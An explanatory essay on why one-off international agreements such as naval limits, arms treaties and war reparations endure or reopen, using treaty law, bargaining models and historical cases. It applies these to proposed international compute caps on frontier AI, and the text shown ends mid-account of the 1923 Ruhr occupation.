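# Why one-off international agreements on technology limits and debts last or reopen, and what this means for AI

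## What a one-off settlement is and how it can come undone

A one-off international agreement is one that states negotiate once to settle a matter, with no later rounds of bargaining planned. Governments have used such agreements to cap warships and missiles, to fix what one country owes another after a war, and to resolve claims over past wrongs. An agreement reopens when its terms come back into dispute. Its durability is how long its terms both stay in force and constrain what the parties do.

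One-off agreements vary widely in how long they last. In the Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817, the United States and Britain limited their naval forces on the Great Lakes. The political scientist Harold Jacobson (1984), in *The Crisis in Arms Control*, called it an exceptional achievement, especially because it had lasted. The naval treaties that the great powers signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 were gone before the Second World War. Durability now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because several researchers propose that states agree on limits to the most powerful systems, and nobody knows whether such limits would hold.

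### Limits on a technology, and settlements of debts or claims

Some one-off agreements limit a technology. The parties promise to hold no more than a certain number of missiles, or to build no warship above a certain tonnage, for as long as the treaty is in force. Other agreements settle a debt or a claim. A debtor accepts a schedule of payments, as Germany did for its reparations under the Young Plan of 1929, or a government accepts a sum of money and gives up further demands.

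These agreements differ in what remains after they end. Under Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that codifies how treaties begin, bind and end, termination releases the parties from further performance but does not affect rights and legal situations that performance has already created. Payments a debtor has already made still stand, but a state that has scrapped its missiles may build new ones once the treaty is over. A claims settlement can therefore achieve most of its purpose in the first few years, while a limit on a technology has to hold every year. A payment schedule that runs for decades is more like a technology limit than a waiver of claims, because the debtor could stop paying at any instalment.

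Not everyone who signs an arms limit expects it to be final. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 article, distinguishes three motives for negotiating such limits. Advocates of disarmament see each treaty as a step towards the next, and governments seeking an advantage over a rival see it as part of a longer campaign. Advocates of stability want to remove the weapons that reward striking first. Only they favour fixed, self-contained commitments, and they consider revising them a mistake. The article shows that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, drew support for all three reasons at once. Supporters of the same treaty, even within a single government, can therefore disagree about whether it is a permanent settlement or a temporary convenience.

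The closest AI equivalent of a tonnage limit is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule or ban applies. Training computation is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) bases a study of how an AI agreement might end on such a cap, and considers it easier to verify than a limit on what a model can do. However, computation is only a proxy for capability. Finke points out that even a cap below the size of today's usual training runs would not pause AI development, because better training data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. If algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a given amount of computation yields) doubles, a developer can do under the cap what used to take twice the computation.

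### Six ways to reopen an agreement

*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of what makes arms control endure, traces several agreements to the point where they ended or nearly ended. Those agreements and a few other cases illustrate six ways a settlement can come undone.

- Expiry: New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, ran out in 2026.
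- Withdrawal: the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and left in 2002.
- Breach and suspension: Russia developed a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 prohibited, and separately suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium.
- Forced renegotiation: the United States abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, vowing to negotiate a different one.
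- Refusal at home: by 1984, on Jacobson's count, the United States had signed but not ratified three post-war arms treaties, though it said that it would abide by them.
- Obsolescence, where the parties keep the text but it no longer constrains anyone: the American and Soviet pledges of 1991 to cut short-range nuclear weapons still stand on paper, yet they did not restrain Russia when it expanded its arsenal in the 2000s.

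In practice these routes overlap. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russia's breach, so the treaty's end counts as both a breach and a withdrawal. New START expired, but Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. The legal form of an ending is therefore a poor guide to its cause. Obsolescence is also easy to miss, because no party has to announce it and it has no set date.

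### What the law provides by default

Most arms treaties contain their own rules on leaving. Where a treaty has none, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* supplies them, and under it treaties continue by default. Every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith (Article 26). A party may end or leave it only as the treaty or the Convention allows (Article 42).

Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty on the terms written into it, and the parties may end the treaty at any time if they all agree. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no exit clause, no party may legally withdraw unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party with such a right must give at least twelve months' notice.

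Article 60 deals with material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty without a legal ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. With more parties the rules are stricter:

- The other parties may suspend or terminate the treaty if they agree unanimously.
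- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the treaty is of such a kind that one party's breach radically changes the position of all.

A cap on weapons or on AI training seems to fit the last description, since each party's restraint makes sense only if the others also hold back.

A state might try to use Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, to leave an agreement that events have overtaken, but the article is very hard to use. It forbids a party to rely on a change of circumstances unless the change was fundamental and the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Even then, a party may not use the article to leave a boundary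 treaty, or if its own breach caused the change.

The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project, holding that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed "only in exceptional cases". Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build joint works on the Danube for energy, flood control and navigation, in a treaty with no exit clause. Hungary suspended its share of the work, and on 19 May 1992 it declared that the treaty would end six days later. It argued, among other things, that the political order had changed, that the project had become less profitable, and that environmental knowledge and law had advanced. The Court rejected all three arguments. It found that political conditions were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose to have been an essential basis of consent, and that any fall in profitability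 was too small to transform the parties' obligations. The environmental developments were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had articles that allowed the parties to take account of them.

Hungary's argument from breach also failed, partly because Hungary gave notice of termination too early. Czechoslovakia had begun its own works to divert the Danube, but it broke the treaty only when it diverted the water in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. Hungary's own earlier violations had in any case prejudiced its right to terminate. The Court also held that violations by both sides did not end the treaty.

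Finke seems optimistic in suggesting that Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Finke also recommends a withdrawal clause for that very event, and parties who have planned for an event can hardly say later that they did not foresee it. Moreover, a compute cap obliges members to train nothing above a certain size, and a rival's gains don't change that duty. They only make it more burdensome to honour, and the Danube judgment gives little reason to think that a heavier burden alone is enough. A government that wants a way out in such cases would have to write one into the treaty.

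### Why a party keeps its word

The Danube treaty was still in force after the 1997 judgment, although the Court found that neither side had complied with it. The law can establish who is in the wrong, but it rarely compels a powerful state to meet its obligations. For limits on technology between great powers, it is more useful to ask whether the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party would rather keep it than break it, given how the others would respond.

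Game theorists study the problem as a repeated game in which two states choose in every period whether to comply or cheat. A period is the time it takes to notice a violation and respond to it. In one period, a state gets T if it cheats while the other complies, C if both comply, and R in the contest after the agreement collapses, where T is greater than C and C is greater than R. Each state values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1. A patient government has a d close to 1, while one that is desperate or expects to lose office soon has a lower d.

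Suppose that each side answers any violation by abandoning the agreement for good, which is the harshest response available. A state that always complies gets C now, dC in the next period, d²C in the one after, and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T once and R ever after, or T + dR/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second, and rearranging gives the condition

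d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is the full payoff of cheating, T, minus the payoff of the contest that follows, R.

Suppose T = 4, C = 3 and R = 1. The condition then requires d to be at least 1/3, so a state that values the next period half as much as the present one (d = 1/2) will comply, because it gets 6 by keeping the agreement and 5 by breaking it. Now suppose a change in technology raises T alone, to 7. The required d rises to 2/3. The same state still gets 6 from complying but now gets 8 from cheating, so the agreement is no longer self-enforcing even though its text hasn't changed.

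Changes in the other payoffs can do similar damage.

| What has changed | T | C | R | Lowest d at which the state complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; terms as signed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Cheating brings a larger gain | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The state expects to do better in a contest | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Compliance brings less | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

A state that has grown stronger since it signed fits the third row, because its outside option (what it can expect without an agreement) has improved. A debtor whose payments have become harder to bear fits the fourth. The model is crude. It assumes that after a violation there is always a next period in which the injured side can respond, which is especially doubtful for AI. If one round of cheating could win an irreversible lead, the threat of a later contest would deter very little.

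### Judging durability from the record

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the best-known warning against judging a new treaty's chances by counting how many past treaties lasted. It was a response to a group of scholars, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars argued that breaches usually come from vague wording, lack of capacity or social and economic upheaval, and that the remedy is better management and more openness, with little need for sanctions.

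Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed the inference drawn from it. States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect somebody to break. The treaties on record are therefore a selected sample, with few of those that states would be most tempted to violate. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

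Selection can also mislead in another way, since an agreement may last because it asks for very little. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. As depth increases, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. In their example, two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff if left to themselves, and they discount the future at 5 percent a period. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

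The arms control record gives this argument a good deal of support. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none. It let the Soviet Union finish those under construction and did little to stop either side from improving its weapons. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. By contrast, the Washington naval treaty required far more, and Downs and colleagues report that it was also violated the most. In trade, where commitments deepened over time, governments also strengthened the means of punishing violations.

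The START treaty of 1991 is an awkward case, because it cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent without any strong provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements like this exist, but doubt that START was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons had ceased to exist. That may be right, but it also shows how hard depth is to measure, since a critic can make almost any deep treaty look shallow by changing the assumption about what states would otherwise have done. They admit that their estimates of depth are crude. The model implies that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, but the claim that most existing treaties are shallow rests on case-by-case judgement.

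The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but its survival may be weak evidence that it restrained its members. *The Irreversibility Paradox* covers six agreements and describes only this one as still in force and working relatively well. Yet the convention has no formal verification, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had kept up an offensive weapons programme in violation of it. The United States stayed in anyway because it had little wish for such weapons itself. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces quoted in the study, similarly says that limits on producing plutonium succeeded because neither side needed any more of it.

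A compute cap could also produce a misleading record of compliance. If the parties set it above the largest training run that anyone plans, all of them will comply without giving anything up, and several years of compliance won't be evidence of how they would behave under a cap that constrained them. The cap's depth would change over time. As developers come to want larger runs, the same FLOP limit will rule out runs they would otherwise do, and the gain from cheating, T, will rise. Meanwhile, better algorithms will allow more capable models below the limit, so the parties could be giving up more each year for less protection.

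## When relative power changes after signing

A state may accept a smaller share than its rival because it would lose a contest between them. If its prospects without the agreement later improve, it has less reason to keep it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the standard account of why states cannot simply solve the problem of such changes by bargaining. War harms both sides, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting, yet states sometimes fail to reach one or to keep it. Fearon attributed this partly to the commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep terms that it will later have the power and the motive to change. The same reasoning applies to any contest that harms both sides and that states would enter without an agreement, including an arms race.

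### The range in which a division holds

Suppose that two sides, A and B, divide something worth 1. A receives x and B receives the rest. If they enter a contest instead, A wins the whole with probability p, and the contest costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A can then expect p − a from a contest, and B can expect 1 − p − b. Neither side gains by starting one as long as

p − a ≤ x ≤ p + b.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. He illustrates it with two people who have to share $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

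Suppose the sides sign a division of x = 0.60 when p is 0.60, and a contest would reduce each side's payoff by 0.10. The range of divisions both sides would accept runs from 0.50 to 0.70. If A then grows stronger, the agreement holds until p passes 0.70. At p = 0.65, the range is 0.55 to 0.75, which still includes 0.60. At p = 0.75, the range is 0.65 to 0.85. A now expects 0.65 from a contest but has only 0.60 under the agreement, so it would rather reopen the terms.

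Even at p = 0.75, both sides would prefer some new terms to a contest. B could concede another 0.05 or more and still do better than by fighting. A shift in power therefore need not lead to war or an arms race, but it does end the original settlement, which is what matters when the parties meant to sign only once.

The formula also suggests that a hard bargain is fragile. The division above could survive a change in p of 0.10 in either direction because it lay in the middle of the range. If B had pressed A down to 0.52, a rise in p of just over 0.02 would have undone it. Negotiators still have reason to press hard, especially when the terms will bind for a long time, as Fearon argued in a 1998 article.

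The width of the range is a + b, so an agreement can survive a larger change in power when the two sides expect a contest to be more costly. Weisiger argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) that leaders of today's great powers show little interest in arms control largely because they don't see the lack of an agreement as very costly. An earlier generation came to see that cost only after the Cuban missile crisis. He expects leaders to become harder to persuade the longer states own nuclear weapons without using them.

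The two sides may also disagree about p. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts A's chance at 0.50, then with costs of 0.10 each, A will insist on at least 0.65 and B will give up no more than 0.60. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, but explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

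### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

So far p has changed without warning, but often both sides can see the change coming. The agreement may then be at risk before any power has shifted. A state that expects to grow stronger would like to promise to keep its later demands modest, so that its rival doesn't attack while it is still weak. But once it is strong, it has no reason to keep the promise. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are good. In Fearon's words, it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

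Germany and Austria-Hungary were in something like this position in 1914. German leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would let it press harder in the Balkans and so threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Even if Russia had wanted to promise moderation, nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon treats this as only part of the explanation, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause it.

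Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the difference between everything there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by fighting. Suppose that fighting permanently destroys a fraction k of the thing at stake, and that A's chance of winning will rise by s in the next period and then stay there. If B is patient enough, it will fight now whenever

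s(1 − k) > k.

With k = 0.10, a rise of a little over 0.11 is enough.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 now and will be 0.8 from the next period on. As in the repeated game described earlier, d is the value today of one unit in the next period. If d = 0.9, the whole stream of benefits is worth 10, and B can expect 4.5 by fighting at once. If B waits, A can offer it at most everything in the first period, which is worth 1. From then on A can insist on 0.72 in each period, because it could win that much by force, and B keeps 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3.52 to B, so B fights. If d = 0.7, fighting is worth 1.5 and waiting can be worth as much as 1.65, so A can offer B enough to prevent a fight.

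Patience helped to sustain the agreement in the repeated game, but here it makes a declining state more dangerous, because a patient state gives more weight to the poor terms it will have to live with later. A government that takes the long view may therefore be a reliable partner only until it expects the state's relative power to decline.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in six steps of 0.05, no single step would exceed the threshold of 0.11. The sides could keep adjusting their terms, and neither would have to fight to avoid a sudden loss.

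Powell found the same mechanism where striking first brings an advantage. A state that negotiates when it could attack gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a transfer of power. He also found it in bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says a main reason was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A series of concessions can keep the peace when each changes the balance of power only slightly, but this is harder when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes it a great deal.

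Arms limits are similar to the cases of the islands and the mountain pass, because a state that scraps weapons gives up some of its ability to punish a later breach. This may be partly why, as Jacobson observed, states are very unlikely to accept an agreement that significantly alters the distribution of military power, though they may agree to proportional cuts for everyone. A rising state can sometimes reassure its rivals by giving up part of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain as well, which Fearon interprets as a way of reducing their incentive to attack it.

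### The Washington naval treaty

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s show how a fixed ratio fared over time. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty at Washington on 6 February 1922 and exchanged ratifications on 17 August 1923. It limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. The official text, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), sets the following totals.

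| Party | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons | Capital-ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Carriers were usually limited to 27,000 tons, though each party could build two of up to 33,000. The parties also gave up their capital ship building programmes and, with a few exceptions, agreed to lay down no new capital ships for ten years from November 1921.

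The treaty made clear which ships had to be disposed of by naming every capital ship that each navy could keep, including 18 American, 22 British and 10 Japanese ones. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, whether finished or under construction. A navy had six months from the treaty's entry into force to remove such a ship's guns and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. Six of the listed ships, including the *Delaware* and the *Thunderer*, also had to be disposed of once their replacements were complete.

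Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases in specified Pacific territories, so a fleet that crossed the ocean to attack would have few bases at the other end. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the limits on battleships and bases together as an attempt to favour defence in the Pacific. This makes sense in Fearon's model, because any advantage for the defender widens the range of bargains that both sides will keep.

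The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap the number of cruisers or other smaller warships, and the naval powers soon competed in building cruisers. France and Japan in particular used the uncapped types of vessel to make up for their inferiority in capital ships, according to Pen & Sword's description of its book *Warships After London*.

Britain and the United States tried to close the gap in a second treaty, signed in London on 22 April 1930, which extended the ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, it divided cruisers into heavy and light types to suit the navies' different needs, and again allowed Japan a smaller fleet than the other two. The treaty also extended the pause in building replacement capital ships through 1936, as shown in the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the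 Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy took little part in the new limits. The UK Parliament's record of the treaty dates their ratifications to 6 November 1936, less than two months before it expired.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that Japan and Germany both broke naval commitments between the wars, as well as seeking every advantage the rules allowed. But Japan ended the Washington treaty lawfully, by giving notice. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would remain in force until 31 December 1936, and would continue after that unless a party had given notice at least two years earlier. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, according to *America's Best History*. *Time* reported within days that both naval treaties would end on the last day of 1936, and they did. (Finke places the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was not yet thirteen years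 old.) Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty in 1936, but it had little effect without Japan.

### Why Japan left

If Japan's relative power had risen far enough, the model would easily explain its departure, because the agreed division would have fallen outside the range. The figures for 1922 do fit the model. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan began the negotiations with 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States and 18 percent of its economic output. Its government preferred the treaty to an arms race that it expected to lose. The treaty's 60 percent ratio was slightly more than Japan had at sea and far more than it could have maintained in a long arms race.

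It is much harder to find a change by 1934 large enough to reverse this calculation. The Depression had hurt the United States badly, but the American economy was still several times the size of Japan's. Japan's exit also freed the United States and Britain to fortify their Pacific islands, which the treaty had restricted to Japan's benefit. A government comparing only its prospects with and without the treaty had good reasons to stay. Japan may have been thinking of a short war close to home, in which industrial output would matter less and its chances were better. This argument is plausible, but it would have applied nearly as well in 1922.

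Resentment of the ratio is a stronger candidate explanation. Many Japanese naval officers had wanted at least 70 percent of American strength and regarded 60 percent as an imposition. *The Purposes of Arms Control* also says that the United States and Britain imposed the ratio. In the model's terms, these officers thought the division lay at or beyond the edge of the range from the first day. Yet Japan signed, kept to the capital-ship limits for years, and accepted further ratios in 1930, so resentment alone cannot explain why it signed twice and then left.

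The people making the decision had changed. Civilian cabinets had accepted both treaties over the objections of part of the navy, and the London treaty was especially controversial in Japan. In May 1932 a group of naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and party cabinets ended. The governments that followed gave much more weight to the armed services. In the naval talks of 1934 Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and both refused.

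The date of the notice is weak evidence for this explanation, even though it came less than three years after the murder. No party could end the treaty before 31 December 1936, and ending it then required notice by the end of 1934. Japan gave notice two days before that deadline. It may have wanted to leave for years, so the date shows when Japan could leave more clearly than when it stopped accepting the agreement. The better evidence is that in 1930 a different government faced the same complaint about ratios and signed.

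An old grievance combined with a change of government therefore explains the case better than a shift in power. Fearon's model is still useful, because p, a and b are leaders' judgements. A cabinet that thinks more highly of its navy, or cares less about the cost of an arms race, will have a different range from its predecessor even if nothing material has changed. A treaty's drafters cannot predict who will be in office in twelve years as reliably as they can count ships.

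### Ceasefires and laboratory bargaining

One naval treaty is too little evidence to judge how much relative power matters in general. Political scientists who study how long peace lasts after a war have more cases, although a ceasefire is only loosely comparable to a limit on a technology. They disagree about whether the terms of a settlement or the military situation behind it matters more.

Suzanne Werner (1999), in *The Precarious Nature of Peace*, compared several reasons why former enemies go back to war. She concluded that peace depended mostly on whether one of them later had an incentive to renegotiate, especially because their relative power had changed. This is consistent with the range. Failure to resolve the original dispute or enforce the settlement mattered less in her analysis.

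In *Scraps of Paper?*, Virginia Page Fortna (2003) studied ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to the late 1990s and found that peace lasted longer where the agreement was stronger. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions to handle disputes all seemed to help. She still found an effect after controlling, as far as her data allowed, for how favourable conditions for peace already were. This was her answer to scholars who held that agreements merely reflect those conditions.

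Two years later Werner and Amy Yuen replied in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005). They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles had gone consistently one way, so that both sides could see what terms their strength would support. Strong provisions did not appear to offset the added risk from outside pressure.

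These findings are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests. A demilitarised zone makes a surprise attack harder and more damaging to the attacker. This widens the range of terms that both sides prefer to war, so a settlement can survive a larger change in power, but it does not change how the settlement divides what was in dispute. Terms that one side accepted only under outside pressure may still fall outside a somewhat wider range. None of the studies can fully rule out selection effects. Negotiators may add strong provisions where they expect trouble, which would hide part of the benefit, or they may manage to agree on them only where peace was already likely.

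A laboratory experiment avoids that problem because the experimenter decides who faces which conditions. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Dustin Tingley (2011) tested the prediction that patience can make bargaining break down more often. His subjects bargained over a resource for real money, in a game where bargaining strength would change and each round might be followed by another. A higher chance of further rounds gives the future more weight, just as a higher d does in Powell's model. As predicted, Tingley found that it made costly breakdowns more frequent.

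The experiment makes it more credible that people who can see a shift in power coming will act on it. But its participants were students or other volunteers playing for modest sums, and unlike governments, they had no parliaments or armed services that resent the terms. The experiment also does not measure how often states act on such expectations, and Fearon's own caution about 1914 suggests that the expectation of decline usually works together with other causes.

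### A frozen lead in AI

The parties to an agreement limiting AI would start from unequal positions. Citing an estimate by Emberson (2026), Finke assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of China's, the next closest, and notes that even small changes in this gap may affect what the parties want from an agreement. A limit that stops both countries where they are would preserve the American lead and deny China the chance to catch up. China might still accept it, much as Japan did in 1922, because it expects to lose an unrestrained race.

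The follower's reasons to comply would weaken as the gap narrowed. Let A be the leader, with x = 0.60, p = 0.60 and costs of 0.10 on each side, as before. The follower receives 0.40 under the agreement and expects 0.30 from a race. Suppose the follower then improves its chips or algorithms until the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.45. The follower now expects 0.45 from a race (a 0.55 chance of winning, minus costs of 0.10), which is more than the 0.40 it gets by complying. The leader could keep the follower in the agreement by conceding another 0.05, but it might not want to reward a rival for catching up.

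A rise in the value of leading can have the same effect even if the gap between the parties stays constant. Fearon measures the costs a and b relative to what a side could gain by winning. If the prize doubles in value and the cost of racing does not change, a and b fall from 0.10 to 0.05, and a range that ran from 0.50 to 0.70 shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.65. A change of 0.06 in p would then be enough to upset a division in the middle of the range, which would have survived it before. Progress in AI is likely to make winning look more valuable, so the parties could find their agreement harder to keep.

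A gap in months also does not translate directly into p. If progress speeds up, a seven-month lead means a larger difference in what the models can do. If a country needs years to turn better models into economic or military strength, seven months may hardly matter. Each government would have to estimate p for itself, and each has private information about its laboratories. Both could overrate their chances, as in the case where no division satisfied both sides.

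Whether a compute threshold would freeze the lead depends on where the parties set it. If the threshold is well above the follower's largest training runs, the follower can keep making them larger until it reaches the limit, while the leader has to stop there, so the lead would shrink. A leader that foresees this is in the position of B in Powell's example. It is strong now but expects to be weaker, so it has a reason to leave while it is still ahead. A lower threshold would reassure the leader but give the follower more to complain about.

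These shifts could also come much faster than shifts in naval power did. The Washington treaty let a navy begin a replacement battleship three years before the old one was due to retire, which suggests roughly how long construction took. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Governments seldom renegotiate anything important in that time, and by Powell's reasoning, a change in power is most dangerous when it happens faster than the parties can adjust their terms.

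Fearon's discussion of compensation suggests that the leader could make a frozen lead more acceptable by leaving the limit alone and giving the follower something else of value, such as access to advanced models or a share of the income from them. That would make compliance more valuable to the follower without starting a race to adjust the ratio. But Weisiger warns that once a government shows that it badly wants an arms agreement, its rival will try to win concessions in other disputes in return, and its own legislators may then object to those concessions. Some forms of compensation would also strengthen the follower, which brings back the problem of the mountain pass.

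Fear of the race could do more to preserve an agreement. If both governments believe that an unrestrained race might end in disaster for everyone, a and b are large and the range is wide enough to absorb considerable changes in the gap. Finke assumes that the signatories would regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. That is reasonable when they sign, since they would hardly negotiate otherwise, but the belief may not last. If the agreement works, years could pass without a serious accident, and governments might begin to doubt the danger, as Weisiger expects with nuclear weapons that nobody uses. The range would then narrow even if the gap had not changed.

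## When the burden exceeds what the debtor can or will pay

An agreement can also reopen while the balance of power stays the same, because one party finds its terms too burdensome to keep. Debt settlements show this most clearly, because a payment schedule fixes what the debtor owes each year, sometimes for decades, while the debtor's income rises and falls with export prices, recessions and wars. In a bad enough year, the payment due is more than the debtor is willing to pay to avoid default. Creditors can then collect more by negotiating a lower sum than by insisting on the full one, which would bring in little.

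### What creditors can collect

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, worked out how much a government will pay if it can always ask for new terms. Writing after a wave of defaults in developing countries, they thought inability to pay was never really the problem. Apart from Chile, no major Latin American debtor owed as much as one year's national output. They thought governments pay because creditors can disrupt their trade, by seizing shipments and bank accounts through the courts and by cutting off short-term trade credit. They did not think reputation was the main reason, since a defaulter could use the money it saved to buy insurance and other financial assets abroad.

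In the model, a country produces goods that sell abroad for P times what they are worth at home. If it exports while in default, it loses a fraction β of the revenue. The country and its banks take turns proposing how to divide the revenue, and delay costs both of them. The banks end up with the share

q = min[(γ + δ)/(2γ + δ + r), (P − 1)/P, β],

where r is the interest rate the banks can earn elsewhere, δ is the rate at which the debtor discounts the future, and γ is the rate at which unsold goods spoil. The first expression in the brackets is the split that the two sides would reach if only their impatience mattered, with the more impatient side getting less. The expression (P − 1)/P is the entire gain from trade as a share of revenue, and the country would sooner consume its goods at home than pay more than that. The limit β applies because the country could also export without a deal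 and put up with the seizures. The smallest of the three decides what the banks get, so a harsher penalty helps them only if β was the smallest.

Suppose exports are worth 100 a year, P is 1.25, δ is 0.10, and r and γ are both 0.05. Let β be 0.10, the low end of what Peruvian officials thought it would cost to evade trade sanctions after a total default. The three expressions come to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, so the banks can collect 10 a year. At 5 percent interest, those payments are worth 200. The debt is worth 200 to the banks whether its face value is 250 or 500, so cutting it from 500 to 400 neither hurts the banks nor helps the debtor. A promise to pay more than 200 therefore settles little, because the two sides will bargain over it again when the money falls due.

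Even a modest repayment schedule can fail. A payment of 8 a year looks safe when creditors could extract 10, but if exports fall to 60, they can extract only 6, and the debtor has reason to reopen the terms. If exports rise to 150, creditors could extract 15 but are still owed only 8. A fixed schedule thus exposes them to bad years without giving them a share of the gains in good ones. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lenders may do best to set the face value so high that the debtor partly defaults in all but the best years. Creditors then have a claim on the gains in every good year, but must renegotiate in nearly all the others.

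### German reparations, 1921 to 1932

The victors of the First World War repeatedly revised their demands on Germany. The Federal Reserve Bulletin (1922) records that in July 1920 they assigned 52 percent of German payments to France and 22 percent to Britain. They did not set the total until May 1921, in the London Schedule, and they made Germany accept it by threatening to occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region.

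| Settlement | What Germany was to pay | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| London Schedule, 1921 | 132 billion gold marks in all, through annual payments of 2 billion plus 26 percent of the value of exports | Germany asked for more time within the year; occupation of the Ruhr, 1923 |
| Dawes Plan, 1924 | 1 billion in the first year, rising to 2.5 billion in the fifth; no new total | Replaced after five years |
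| Young Plan, 1930 | About 2 billion a year on average for 37 years, then smaller sums until 1988 | Suspended in 1931 |
| Lausanne agreement, 1932 | A final 3 billion in bonds | Never ratified or paid |

The schedule divided the 132 billion debt into A bonds worth 12 billion, B bonds worth 38 billion and C bonds worth 82 billion. The C bonds would bear no interest until an Allied commission decided that Germany could afford them, and few of the officials involved expected that to happen. In practice, Germany therefore owed 50 billion. The larger figure let Allied governments avoid telling their voters how little they would get, but it also gave German politicians an enormous number to campaign against.

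Germany soon fell behind even on the smaller debt. According to the chronology in *The reparation problem, 1918-1924*, Germany asked in November 1922 to pause cash payments and most deliveries of goods for three or four years. France replied in December that any pause in 1923 would require additional guarantees, and the Allied premiers unanimously rejected a new German plan. After the commission declared Germany in default on timber and coal, French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr in January 1923.

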